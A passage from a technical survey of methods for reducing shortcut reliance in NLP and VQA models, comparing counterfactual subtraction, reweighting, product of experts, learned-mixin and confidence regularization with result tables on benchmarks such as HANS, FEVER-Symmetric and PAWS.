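| Answer | Question score z_q | Image and combined score z_v + z_k | Fused score | Score from the question alone | TIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 3 | 1.5 | −0.01 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
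| Green | 0 | 1 | −0.31 | −0.69 | 0.38 |

Yellow has the higher fused score, and it still leads by 1.5 to 1 when the question branch is dropped, but green has the higher total indirect effect. The subtraction therefore does more than ignore the question. It moves the prediction toward the answer that the question made less likely, which corrects an error if the bananas are green and creates one if they are yellow.

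The fusion function in RUBi, an earlier method, can have the opposite tendency. It is h = z_k · σ(z_q), which gives a total indirect effect of (z_k − c) · σ(z_q). A higher question score therefore raises an answer's effect whenever z_k is above c, whereas under log σ it lowers the effect whenever z_v + z_k is above 2c. Niu and colleagues prefer the total indirect effect to the natural indirect effect because it keeps the question's useful context, such as that "what color" calls for a color. How that context changes an answer's effect depends on the fusion function, which the causal graph does not determine.

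### What CF-VQA gains and what it costs

The probing dataset is VQA-CP, which redistributes the questions of VQA so that the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and test. Niu and colleagues compared three ways of using the same base model, S-MRL, on version 2:

| Method | All questions | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 37.1% | 41.4% | 12.5% | 41.6% |
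| Trained with extra branches, which are dropped at test time | 48.3% | 74.6% | 21.0% | 42.0% |
| Trained with extra branches, direct effect subtracted | 55.1% | 90.6% | 21.5% | 45.6% |

Of the 18-point gain, 11 points come from training with the extra branches and 7 from the subtraction. Most of the improvement is on yes/no questions.

Niu and colleagues also report accuracy on the validation set of VQA v2, the dataset from which VQA-CP v2 is made. With their method, S-MRL fell from 63.1% to 60.9%, while another base model, UpDn, stayed at 63.5%. These scores must come from models trained separately on VQA v2, because the VQA-CP training set includes questions from the VQA v2 validation set, and a model trained on it would already have seen part of the test. The scores therefore show how the method changes accuracy when models are trained and tested on VQA v2, but not how much accuracy the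 model that scored 55.1% on VQA-CP would lose on data like its own training data.

That model scored 57.9% on a better test, 8,000 questions that Niu and colleagues held out from the VQA-CP training set. There is no matching score for the ordinary model, so we don't know how much accuracy debiasing lost, but the yes/no questions give some indication. The debiased model answered 66.2% of them correctly on the held-out data and 90.6% on the test set, where the usual answers differ from those in training. Scoring 24 points higher where the training pattern fails looks like over-correction, unless the test questions are also much easier. With UpDn and CF-VQA's other fusion function, which multiplies the branches' σ values, the model scored higher on the held-out yes/no questions (79.1%) than on the test ones (74.8%).

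*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) criticizes work on VQA-CP more broadly, arguing that researchers designed almost all the published methods to do well on the benchmark's test set, where over-correction can also raise the score.

### Two ways to apply the subtraction to text

Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues applied the idea to natural language inference, fact verification and paraphrase detection. Their main model is BERT, and their shortcut-only model is a logistic regression on a few hand-chosen features. For inference and paraphrase detection, these features are the share of overlapping words and whether the pair fits HANS's subsequence or constituent rule. For FEVER, they include negation phrases and the words and word pairs most closely associated with a label.

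They tested two definitions of the cause, or "treatment". Let P_m be the main model's probability for a label and P_b the shortcut-only model's.

- **The shortcut as treatment.** The text is the mediator, as in the three-node graph from the first section, and the score is the total indirect effect, log σ(P_b + P_m) − log σ(P_b + c). This is CF-VQA's formula with two branches.
- **The model as treatment.** The comparison is between using BERT and using the shortcut-only model, and the score is P_m − c · P_b. The parameter c sets the strength of the correction.

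Both versions fit c on validation data to match the confidence of the two terms in the subtraction, not to maximize accuracy.

Consider a sentence pair with high word overlap. The main model leans toward entailment, and the shortcut-only model leans further. The probabilities are invented:

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Shortcut-only model | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
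| Score with the model as treatment, c = 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Score with the shortcut as treatment, c = 1/3 | 0.06 | −0.01 | −0.10 |

With the model as treatment, the answer changes from entailment to neutral. The new answer is right if the pair is one of HANS's non-entailments, but wrong if it is an ordinary MNLI entailment whose author reused the premise's words. The formula uses only the two sets of probabilities, so it gives the same answer in both cases.

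The answer changes from entailment to neutral only if

P_m(entailment) − P_m(neutral) < c · [P_b(entailment) − P_b(neutral)].

In this case, 0.30 is less than 0.34. If the main model had given entailment 0.65 and neutral 0.25, its answer would not have changed. The subtraction can therefore reverse only predictions that the main model makes with fairly low confidence. This limits the loss of accuracy on the original test set, but it also leaves confident mistakes uncorrected.

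When the shortcut is the treatment, subtracting its direct effect gives nearly the same result as dropping the shortcut-only model, because log σ is close to linear between 0 and 1, where probabilities lie. Consistent with this, BERT scored 31.34 on PAWS both without any subtraction and with the constant fixed at one divided by the number of labels.

### Results on MNLI, FEVER and QQP

Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues also applied the subtraction to BERT models already trained with debiasing methods, including product of experts and confidence regularization, Utama and colleagues' method of lowering confidence where the shortcut is strong. Each cell below gives the score on the original test set followed by the score on the probing dataset. MNLI and FEVER scores are accuracies. QQP scores are macro-F1, the average across labels of F1, which combines precision and recall.

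| Training | Prediction | MNLI / HANS | FEVER / FEVER-Symmetric | QQP / PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Standard | 84.83 / 65.55 | 86.25 / 57.41 | 94.03 / 31.34 |
| Ordinary | Shortcut as treatment | 84.82 / 66.66 | 86.46 / 57.82 | 93.97 / 31.96 |
| Ordinary | Model as treatment | 84.78 / 68.08 | 86.47 / 58.02 | 93.81 / 35.12 |
| Product of experts | Standard | 84.21 / 69.86 | 85.45 / 60.92 | 93.23 / 43.97 |
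| Product of experts | Model as treatment | 83.94 / 72.24 | 84.98 / 61.70 | 92.81 / 50.70 |
| Confidence regularization | Standard | 85.10 / 66.32 | 86.38 / 60.08 | 92.73 / 32.69 |
| Confidence regularization | Model as treatment | 84.92 / 70.99 | 80.74 / 61.59 | 91.51 / 58.50 |

On ordinary BERT, the subtraction barely changes accuracy on MNLI and improves it only slightly on HANS. Treating the model as the cause lowers MNLI accuracy by 0.05 points and raises HANS accuracy by 2.5. Results are similar for larger models that Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues downloaded and did not retrain. RoBERTa-large went from 88.61% to 88.63% on MNLI and from 73.13% to 75.07% on HANS, while BART-large lost 0.1 points on MNLI and gained 2.4 on HANS.

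The loss of accuracy on the original test set varies much more after confidence regularization. On FEVER, the subtraction lowers accuracy by 5.6 points on the original data and raises it by 1.5 points on the symmetric pairs and by less than 0.1 on a second version of the symmetric set. On QQP, it lowers accuracy by 1.2 points on the original data and raises it by 25.8 on PAWS. Most PAWS pairs are non-paraphrases, so any shift away from answering "paraphrase" raises accuracy there.

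The rule about close calls suggests why it is risky to combine subtraction with confidence regularization. Regularization has already shrunk the main model's lead for the label that the shortcut favors, so a second correction overturns more answers, including correct ones. Setting c to 1 removes the control on the correction's strength. Ordinary BERT then scores 93.41 on QQP and 44.44 on PAWS, a better trade-off than the fitted c gives. After confidence regularization, the same setting lowers QQP to 80.52 and FEVER to 67.41, and even PAWS falls, from 58.50 to 42.21. Fitting c by matching confidence therefore makes the correction too weak for ordinary BERT and, on FEVER, too strong for the regularized model.

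The HANS averages also obscure low scores on non-entailments, the pairs that matter most. Product of experts with subtraction has the highest HANS score in the table, but its accuracy on non-entailments is 79.9% for the lexical overlap rule, 46.7% for the constituent rule and 19.8% for the subsequence rule. Ordinary BERT scored 71.0%, 14.8% and 10.6%. The hardest cases barely improve. For example, "The artist believed the scientists slept" does not entail "The artist believed the scientists", and accuracy on pairs of this form rises only from 0.3% to 1.2%. BERT's mistakes on them are probably too confident for the subtraction to reverse.

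### CORSAIR: masking the input

A shortcut-only model requires someone to name the shortcut's features. Qian, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Inference for Text Classification Debiasing*, avoid this by running the trained classifier itself on masked versions of each document. Their method, CORSAIR, makes three predictions:

- f(x), from the full document;
- f(x̂), from a document with every word masked, which shows the classifier's preference among labels when it has nothing to read;
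- f(x̃), from a document in which only the main content words are masked, which shows what the remaining words suggest by themselves.

An off-the-shelf keyword extractor decides which words are content, about 62% of them on average. The final score is

f(x) − λ̂ · f(x̂) − λ̃ · f(x̃).

A search on validation data picks the two weights, each between −2 and 2, that give the best score. A negative weight adds the supposed bias instead of removing it. The validation data come from the same source as the training data, and if a shortcut works there, choosing weights by their score does not favor removing it.

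Qian and colleagues tested CORSAIR on eleven datasets, from political news to product searches. Average macro-F1 rose from 68.55 to 69.82 for RoBERTa and from 30.14 to 35.34 for TextCNN, a much smaller network. More than half of RoBERTa's total gain came from one dataset of economic texts, where its score rose from 53.55 to 61.31. Its score fell on two small datasets, from 87.92 to 86.45 on partisan news and from 68.76 to 68.10 on citations in scientific papers. The partisan news test set has only 65 documents, so the drop there amounts to about one document.

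These scores are all from original test sets, and most of them rise. Part of the increase may have little to do with shortcuts in the text. The fully masked document gives the same output every time (in practice, Qian and colleagues use the average document representation of the training set), so subtracting it only makes some labels easier to predict and others harder. This adjustment can raise macro-F1 when the training data are unbalanced, because macro-F1 counts rare and common labels equally.

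As evidence of reduced bias, Qian and colleagues measured how far predictions lie from an even spread over the labels, instead of using a probing dataset. For RoBERTa, the average distance fell from 16.14% to 6.64%. A model that only became less confident would also improve on this measure, so the drop does not establish that RoBERTa relies less on particular words.

They also tried training the classifier on the subtracted score directly, so that training and prediction would match. The benefit disappeared, and the model performed like an ordinary one. A network trained to give correct answers after the subtraction can learn to compensate for it, which helps it fit the training labels.

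### Stance, toxic language and images

In stance detection, a model judges whether a tweet supports or opposes a target, such as a politician. On the standard test set, BERT had an F1 of 67.84 without seeing the target and 69.21 with it, so the tweet alone is nearly sufficient. In *Debiasing Stance Detection Models with Counterfactual Reasoning and Adversarial Bias Learning*, Yuan, Zhao and Qin (2022) added a tweet-only branch to BERT and subtracted the tweet's direct effect using CF-VQA's formula. F1 on the original test set rose from 69.21 to 71.45. On tweets about Donald Trump, a target absent from training, it rose from 28.12 to 40.80. When the targets were negated, it rose only from 17.38 to 17.99.

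To leave only shortcuts in the tweet-only branch, they trained it to predict stance but to be bad at recognizing whether the tweet mentions the target and whether it expresses any stance at all. When they let the branch become good at those two tasks, F1 on the original test set fell to 67.73, below ordinary BERT. Subtracting the branch's effect also removes anything useful it has learned, so this loss comes from the method.

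Toxic-language classifiers often flag harmless posts that mention a minority. *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a model with one branch for the whole sentence, one for words from a list of suspect terms, and one that combines them. It then subtracts the direct effect of the listed words from the prediction. For RoBERTa-base, F1 on the original test set of tweets went from 91.70 to 91.86. The false-positive rate on posts with inoffensive identity terms, such as "gay", fell from 8.40% to 2.85%. On a dataset of artificial sentences written in a different style, F1 rose from 81.78 to 86.12.

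The overall score can stay steady even when performance drops within a group. Lu and colleagues also applied the method to RoBERTa-large, trained on a filtered third of the data. Overall F1 hardly changed (91.94 to 91.83), and the false-positive rate on posts with identity terms fell from 8.22% to 3.83%. But F1 on those posts fell from 90.21 to 86.36. Because false positives decreased, the drop in F1 means the model missed more of the toxic posts.

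*Beyond Spurious Signals* (Wu, Huang and Wu, 2025) applies the subtraction to two larger models that read both text and images, Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-4B. To estimate the text shortcut, the method masks the core content of the text and hides the image. It estimates the image shortcut the same way, with text and image swapped. It then subtracts both predictions from the model's prediction on the full input, using weights between 0 and 1 tuned on validation data. This takes three runs of the model per example instead of one.

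| Model, fine-tuned | Sarcasm accuracy, before and after | Sentiment accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 86.74% → 87.68% | 69.79% → 71.46% |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 85.76% → 86.34% | 71.02% → 71.52% |

The subtraction did not lower accuracy in either test, though Qwen2-VL's macro-F1 on sentiment fell slightly, from 61.15 to 60.68. Both tests use original test sets, so they don't measure whether the subtraction reduced reliance on shortcuts.

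Wu and colleagues' fullest system adds experts trained on the masked inputs and a router that decides, for each example, whether to correct for the text, the image, both or neither. With Qwen2-VL it reached 88.42% on sarcasm. A router that used the correct labels to choose the correction would have reached 92.40%. The trained router usually chose no correction and missed most of the examples that needed one. As with the entailment pair above, the correction helps some examples and harms others, and the model's outputs are only weak evidence of which.

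Recent papers apply the approach to other kinds of bias. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (2025) predicts from the total indirect effect to reduce the influence of gender, and *CoLD* (2025) subtracts the effect of length from the scores a model gives to steps in mathematical reasoning.

### Is the subtracted quantity a causal effect?

Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition of the total effect is guaranteed only in linear models, and neural networks are not linear. Wu and colleagues list a similar limitation. The objection applies only to splitting the total effect into the natural direct effect and the *natural* indirect effect, which add up to the total only if the paths do not interact, as in a linear model. The natural direct effect plus the *total* indirect effect always equals the total effect, because the total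 indirect effect is defined as the remainder.

When the paths simply add up, the two indirect effects agree and the meaning of the result is clear, but the subtraction only drops the shortcut branch. The subtraction does more than that only when the paths interact, and then the result includes an interaction that belongs partly to the shortcut. In the banana example, the question score therefore still influences the answer after the "direct effect of the question" is subtracted.

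The method also has to assume a value for the absent input, and Niu and colleagues tested three options. With the same constant for all answers, S-MRL scored 55.1% on VQA-CP. With constants that followed each answer's frequency in the training data, it scored 38.1%, slightly below the published score for the ordinary model (38.5%). With a freely learned constant for each answer, it scored 27.5%. All three are possible ways to represent "no input", and the causal graph gives no reason to prefer the first. Niu and colleagues argue that equal constants give a safe estimate of the direct effect, but the evidence for this choice is its score on VQA-CP, the probing dataset.

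The subtracted effect may also not belong to the model being corrected. In CF-VQA, the question-only branch is part of the trained system, so its direct effect on the fused score is real, although the combined branch may have learned the same shortcut. With the model as treatment, BERT and the logistic regression are trained separately, so the subtraction removes the logistic regression's prediction from a BERT output that never included it. BERT may rely on word overlap more or less than the logistic regression's predictions imply. RoBERTa, for example, did not use four of the ten features that Ravuru and Srivastava tested. Subtracting the predictions of a shortcut-only model built on those four would still change RoBERTa's answers, even though RoBERTa did not rely on them.

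The changes in effect that Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues measured on HANS also do not match the changes in accuracy. They estimated how strongly the shortcut pushes the prediction toward entailment through the text, where zero means no push. For the model trained with product of experts, subtraction with the shortcut as treatment reduced this estimate on the subsequence pairs from 0.251 to 0.019, a drop of more than 90%. Accuracy on the same pairs rose only from 56.4% to 57.4%, and the model still misclassified 84% of the pairs that are not entailments. Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues explain that fusing the two models makes the predictions less confident and that their measure gives better scores to models with low confidence.

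## Training against a model that sees only the shortcut

Subtraction corrects a main model after training. A shortcut-only model can also change how much the main model learns from each example during training. The main model then predicts alone, so these methods add no computation at prediction time.

Below, b is the probability that the shortcut-only model assigns to the correct label. The shortcut is enough to predict the correct label when b is near 1, but it leads to a wrong label when b is near 0, which makes the example a *counterexample* to the shortcut.

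### Building the shortcut-only model

Someone first has to decide what the weak model may see. For word overlap in MNLI, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, used a linear classifier with five features:

- whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise;
- whether all its words occur in the premise;
- what share of its words occur there;
- how far apart in meaning the words of the two sentences are, taking the closest match for each word and averaging;
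- the largest of those distances.

The classifier must split any probability it doesn't give to entailment equally between neutral and contradiction, so it learns only to separate entailment from the other two. Clark and colleagues also gave entailments and non-entailments equal total weight, to stop the classifier from learning which is more common.

Other researchers restrict the input instead of choosing features. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) compares a BERT that reads only the hypothesis, a bag-of-words model that ignores word order, and a model with hand-made features such as overlap and negation. These models scored 52.5%, 66.1% and 65.4% on MNLI, against 35.4% for always guessing the most frequent label. Some of that accuracy comes from legitimate evidence rather than shortcuts. A bag of words narrows down what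 a sentence could mean, even though it cannot show who visited whom. A main model trained to avoid whatever the weak model has learned may lose this information too.

### Reweighting

Inverse-probability reweighting multiplies the training loss on each example by

weight = 1 / b.

An example whose label the shortcut predicts with probability 0.9 gets a weight of 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and one whose label it predicts with probability 0.1 gets a weight of 1/0.1, or 10. Suppose 100 sentence pairs have high overlap and 90 of them are entailments. The entailments then have a total weight of 90 / 0.9 = 100, and the other ten pairs have a total weight of 10 / 0.1 = 100, so high overlap no longer favors either label. Weighting the low-overlap pairs in the same way makes overlap and label independent in the weighted data.

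These weights also make all labels equally common. Multiplying each weight by the frequency of the example's label keeps the original label frequencies. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) illustrates this version with promotions. In a dataset where half of the people are women and 60% of all people were promoted, promoted women would make up 30% of the dataset if promotion were independent of gender. If they make up only 20%, each gets a weight of 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5.

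Reweighting cannot prevent a loss that comes from the data, such as the ten points in the earlier worked example.

Reweighting becomes unstable when there are few counterexamples. A standard measure of the problem is the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. The 100 high-overlap pairs above are equivalent to about 36 equally weighted ones. If 99 of them were entailments, the one exception would have a weight of 100, and the effective sample size would be about 4. A single labeling error could then count as much as 99 correct labels. Reweighting can't remove the shortcut if there are no counterexamples, because there is nothing to upweight.

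*Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) notes that regularizing the weights can help even when their true values are known. In work on images, *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (2024) warns that weights could reach the thousands and scales them down so that the largest is 10. Balancing many cues at once is harder. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) searched for weights that would weaken the links between individual words and labels, and succeeded on three datasets but not on MNLI.

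Clark and colleagues used a different weight, 1 − b, which is 0.1 for the easy example and 0.9 for the counterexample. With two labels, this also balances the high-overlap pairs, since 90 × 0.1 = 10 × 0.9, but no weight can exceed 1. If only one pair in 100 is a counterexample, it still counts as much as the other 99 combined, but all 100 together have little influence on training. The drawback is that examples the shortcut solves with near certainty almost drop out of the training data.

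### Product of experts and residual fitting

*Product of experts* multiplies the two models' probabilities during training:

combined(label) ∝ main(label) × shortcut-only(label)

The symbol ∝ means that the products are rescaled to sum to 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of the combined probability of the correct label, and training updates only the main model. With two labels and a main model that is still undecided at 0.5, the two cases compare as follows:

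| | Shortcut gives the correct label 0.9 | Shortcut gives the correct label 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Product-of-experts loss | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| Main model's probability needed for a combined 95% | 68% | 99.4% |

When the shortcut model predicts the correct label, the combined prediction is already good, so training changes the main model little. When the shortcut model predicts a wrong label, the main model must give a very high probability to the correct one to outweigh it.

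The independence assumption from the worked example justifies this method. If the assumption holds, the best prediction is a product of two factors, apart from a correction for label frequency. The shortcut-only model supplies one factor, so the main model does best by learning the other, which is the shortcut-invariant predictor.

He and colleagues reached the same method by *residual fitting*. They trained the weak model first, froze it, and then trained the main model on what the weak model left unexplained. Adding the two models' scores is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities, so the result is a product of experts. They compared it with the cruder approach of deleting every training example that the weak model classifies correctly. The HANS figures below are F1 scores for the non-entailments.

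| BERT trained on MNLI | MNLI accuracy | HANS: lexical overlap | HANS: subsequence | HANS: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.5% | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 |
| Residual fitting, hypothesis only | 84.3% | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 |
| Residual fitting, bag of words | 82.1% | 75.2 | 29.5 | 40.3 |
| Residual fitting, hand-made features | 81.7% | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 |
| Deletion, hand-made features | 51.7% | 66.0 | 66.3 | 67.3 |

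Deleting all the examples that fit the shortcut over-corrects, because the shortcut then predicts the wrong label in the remaining data. A model that answered "non-entailment" to every HANS pair would have an F1 of 66.7, and every score in the bottom row is close to that.

Training against the hypothesis-only weak model produced the largest gain on the lexical overlap pairs, even though that model never receives the premise and so cannot measure overlap. A higher HANS score is therefore weak evidence that a method has removed the particular shortcut it targeted.

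The drop in MNLI accuracy also depends on the main model. With hand-made features, BERT lost 2.8 points. ESIM, an older recurrent model, lost 9.2 points (from 78.1% to 68.9%), and Decomposable Attention, which ignores word order, lost 13.4 (from 72.2% to 58.8%). The drop is larger when the main model can learn little beyond what the weak model already captures.

### Learned-mixin

Product of experts trusts the shortcut-only model equally on every example. *Learned-mixin*, which Clark and colleagues also introduced, lets the main model adjust that trust:

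combined(label) ∝ main(label) × shortcut-only(label)^g

The main model computes the exponent g, which is never negative, for each input. At g = 1 the method is product of experts, and at g = 0 the shortcut-only model has no effect. At g = 0.5, the shortcut-only model's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25 after rescaling to sum to 1.

To test when this flexibility matters, Clark and colleagues added a token to the start of MNLI hypotheses in three ways. In the first, the token matched the correct label 80% of the time. In the second, it matched only 3% of the time, so it mostly ruled out one wrong answer. In the third, it was 90% reliable in most examples and random in the rest, and a second token, hidden from the shortcut-only model, marked whether the first was reliable or random. Each cell gives accuracy with the token still linked to the label, then with random tokens. The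 main model is a recurrent network.

| Training | Token names the label | Token rules out a label | Reliability varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.5 / 69.4 | 83.6 / 68.1 | 87.9 / 63.2 |
| Reweighting (1 − b) | 82.7 / 75.4 | 83.3 / 70.4 | 85.5 / 69.8 |
| Product of experts | 81.3 / 76.3 | 80.4 / 77.3 | 85.0 / 71.9 |
| Learned-mixin | 81.4 / 76.3 | 78.9 / 77.8 | 77.7 / 75.8 |
| Ordinary, with random tokens in training | 78.9 / 78.9 | 78.9 / 78.9 | 78.9 / 78.9 |

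The bottom row estimates what a model can score without the shortcut. When reliability varies, ordinary training scores 87.9% on the original distribution, but about nine of those points come from the token, and a model that ignores the token loses them. Learned-mixin scores a further 1.2 points below the bottom row on the original distribution and about three points below it with random tokens, and these smaller losses come from the method itself.

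Reweighting has little effect when the token only rules out a label. The shortcut-only model assigns the correct label a probability of about 50% in almost every example, so the weights are nearly equal.

Product of experts works poorly when the shortcut-only model's reliability varies across examples. The second token indicates when that model is unreliable, so the main model learns to cancel its contribution on those examples. On examples with a random token, the main model assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the label that token named, whereas a model that ignored the token would assign 33%. With learned-mixin the average was 34.5%, because it set g to almost zero on those examples and to about 1.9 on the others.

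The main model can also use this freedom to learn the shortcut itself and set g to zero everywhere. To prevent this, Clark and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the shortcut-only model's contribution from becoming uniform. Because they had no separate validation data with a similar shift, they chose the penalty's strength on the probing datasets themselves, which makes the method's scores on those datasets optimistic.

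### Confidence regularization

*Confidence regularization*, the method of Utama and colleagues, changes the training targets instead of the weights. A teacher model, identical in design to the main model, first learns from the data in the ordinary way. The method then flattens the teacher's probabilities according to how well the shortcut predicts the label:

target(label) ∝ teacher(label)^(1 − b)

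The main model learns to match these targets. With two labels, if the teacher gives the correct label a probability of 95%, the target for that label is 57% when b = 0.9 and 93% when b = 0.1. When b = 1, all labels get the same probability.

Flattening the teacher's probabilities never changes which label it ranks first, so the main model still learns the teacher's answer on shortcut examples. When the shortcut gives the right label for most of the training data, as in QQP, most targets are close to an even split between labels, and the main model learns little from them.

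### Scores on the original and probing data

All scores below are for BERT-base (about 110 million parameters), and the MNLI scores are from the matched development set. Clark et al. and Utama et al. both used overlap features for HANS, and Utama et al. also used a hypothesis-only model for MNLI-hard.

| Source | Training | MNLI | Probing dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Ordinary | 84.24% | HANS: 62.40% |
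| | Reweighting (1 − b) | 83.54% | HANS: 69.19% |
| | Product of experts | 82.97% | HANS: 67.92% |
| | Learned-mixin | 84.29% | HANS: 64.00% |
| | Learned-mixin with penalty | 83.97% | HANS: 66.15% |
| Utama and colleagues | Ordinary | 84.3% | HANS: 61.1%; MNLI-hard: 76.8% |
| | Confidence regularization, overlap | 84.3% | HANS: 69.1% |
| | Confidence regularization, hypothesis only | 84.6% | MNLI-hard: 78.3% |
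| | Product of experts, hypothesis only | 83.5% | MNLI-hard: 79.8% |
| | Learned-mixin, hypothesis only | 80.5% | MNLI-hard: 79.2% |

Clark and colleagues found that simple reweighting beat product of experts on both datasets. Their results varied widely between runs, and they suspected that the more complex methods increased the variation. Learned-mixin with hypothesis-only features lost 3.8 points on MNLI and gained 2.4 on MNLI-hard. Utama and colleagues ran it with the default penalty strength because they had no suitable data to tune it on.

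Confidence regularization appears to barely reduce MNLI accuracy, but part of its gain on HANS is unrelated to the shortcut. When Utama and colleagues trained a model on the teacher's unflattened probabilities, HANS accuracy rose from 61.1% to 64.4%, and MNLI accuracy was 84.6%.

The rest of the gain has not proved stable either. When Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2022) reimplemented the method, it reached only 66.32% on HANS, less than a point above ordinary BERT, while product of experts gained 4.3 points.

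Ordinary BERT's HANS score varies more between papers than most methods improve it. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) reports 54.36%, 11 points below the score Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues report. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and the useful figure is the gain over a baseline trained in the same study. *Guide the Learner* (2023) reran the code of several methods to compare them this way. A product of experts that trains both models together gained 0.8 points on HANS and lost 0.6 on MNLI, but its HANS scores varied by about two points between runs.

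Results also differ by task. On FEVER, confidence regularization raised accuracy from 85.8% to 86.4% on the development set and from 57.9% to 60.5% on the symmetric pairs. Product of experts raised accuracy on the symmetric pairs further, to 61.7%, but lowered it to 83.3% on the development set. For models trained on QQP, *DBR* (2025) reports 91.0% on QQP and 33.5% on PAWS for ordinary BERT, 89.0% and 43.0% for confidence regularization, and 86.6% and 56.8% for learned-mixin.

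Training on more counterexamples helps. Utama and colleagues added 2,500 PAWS pairs to the QQP training data and tested on the remaining PAWS pairs. BERT scored 71.63% with ordinary training and 77.05% with confidence regularization.

### When nobody has named the shortcut

Someone has to discover a shortcut before they can design features for it by hand. In 2020, two groups avoided this by each building a weak model that learns shortcuts without anyone having to identify them first.

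Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, added label tokens to part of MNLI and found that BERT learned to follow them early in training, before it could do the task. They therefore trained their weak model, a copy of BERT, for three passes over only 2,000 MNLI examples. It should be right on about 60 to 70% of other training examples and nearly always confident, so that its confident errors identify examples where the shortcut fails.

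Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, limited the model's size instead. They trained TinyBERT, which has about 4 million parameters, on all of MNLI, where it reached 67% accuracy. Although they had not specified any shortcuts, the model learned the two best-known ones in MNLI. When they sorted 1,000 training examples that it got confidently wrong, they found that it had predicted contradiction for a hypothesis with a negation in 43% and entailment for a pair with high overlap in another 43%.

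Both groups then trained BERT against the weak model. The HANS figures for TinyBERT below are averages of the separate scores for entailments and non-entailments.

| Weak model | Training of the main model | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT on 2,000 examples | Ordinary, for comparison | 84.5% | 61.5% |
| | Reweighting (1 − b) | 81.4% | 68.6% |
| | Product of experts | 80.7% | 68.5% |
| | Product of experts with annealing | 81.9% | 66.8% |
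| | Confidence regularization | 83.9% | 67.7% |
| TinyBERT on all of MNLI | Ordinary, for comparison | 84.5% | 62.4% |
| | Product of experts | 81.4% | 68.8% |
| | Product of experts plus ordinary loss | 83.3% | 67.9% |

The gains on HANS are close to those with hand-made features, but most of the drops on MNLI are larger. A general weak model solves more kinds of examples, so the main model learns less from a larger part of the data. Annealing counters this by gradually flattening the weak model's probabilities, which lets the main model learn more from the shortcut examples near the end of training. When Utama and colleagues continued the flattening until the correction disappeared, performance returned to that of ordinary training. Sanh and colleagues instead added the ordinary training loss at about a third of the weight, which recovered two of the three lost points on MNLI and lowered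 HANS accuracy by less than one point.

The results are sensitive to how weak the weak model is. When Sanh and colleagues replaced TinyBERT with a weak model of 41 million parameters, the main model scored 97% on the HANS non-entailments but 3% on the entailments. It scored 28% on MNLI, which is worse than always guessing the most frequent label. The larger weak model had learned much of the real task, and the main model learned to contradict it, so the high score on non-entailments is misleading on its own.

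Training against a general weak model may transfer better than training against a model of one particular shortcut. Utama and colleagues tested models trained with confidence regularization on four other inference datasets. When the shortcut model used overlap features, accuracy rose on two datasets and fell by about half a point on the other two. With the general weak model, accuracy rose on all four, by 0.4 to 3.0 points.

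A later paper, *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023), uses weak models that separate shortcut examples from counterexamples more sharply than TinyBERT does. Accuracy on the lexical overlap non-entailments rose from 66.0% with TinyBERT to 83.7%, and accuracy on the matching entailments fell from 90.2% to 88.4%.

He, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Shortcuts in Language Models with Soft Label Encoding*, treat an ordinary model's high confidence as a sign of a shortcut, so they need no weak model. They then move part of the correct label's probability to an extra, meaningless label. BERT's accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.1% on HANS but fell from 84.5% to 81.2% on MNLI. On FEVER, accuracy improved on both the development set (85.6% to 87.5%) and the symmetric pairs (55.1% to 60.3%). High confidence doesn't always indicate a shortcut,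 since a model can also be confident on an easy example without using one.

### Should shortcut examples count for less?

All these methods assume that if the weak model can solve an example with a shortcut, the main model will solve it that way too. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested this assumption on MNLI and FEVER. They took the examples that both models classified correctly, removed one word at a time, and recorded how much each removal changed the score of the correct label. If the two models responded to different words, they were probably reaching the same answer in different ways. Two people judged 1,000 examples by hand, and their judgments agreed closely with this measure.

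On MNLI, BERT relied on different words from the weak model in about 32% of these examples, whether the weak model was hypothesis-only or TinyBERT. On FEVER, it did so in about a third of examples when compared with a claim-only model and nearly half when compared with TinyBERT. In one MNLI pair, the hypothesis-only model predicted contradiction mainly from "never", while BERT also used "worked" in the premise. In the hypothesis-only comparison, such differences were most common for entailments. For contradictions, BERT mostly used the same cues as the weak model.

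Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that discounting every shortcut example wastes training data, and they suggest a smaller discount for labels where the main model tends to use other evidence. They did not train a model this way, so their study does not measure how much accuracy it would preserve. They also note that a main model that uses different words may be using a different shortcut.

Their objection is strongest against methods that discard an example because the main model supposedly learns nothing useful from it. It is weaker against inverse-probability reweighting, which aims to remove a correlation from the data. An entailment example with high overlap contributes to that correlation even if BERT currently classifies it without relying on overlap. Restoring its full weight would preserve useful training signal but also restore part of the correlation that trains the model to use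 overlap.

### Tests since 2025

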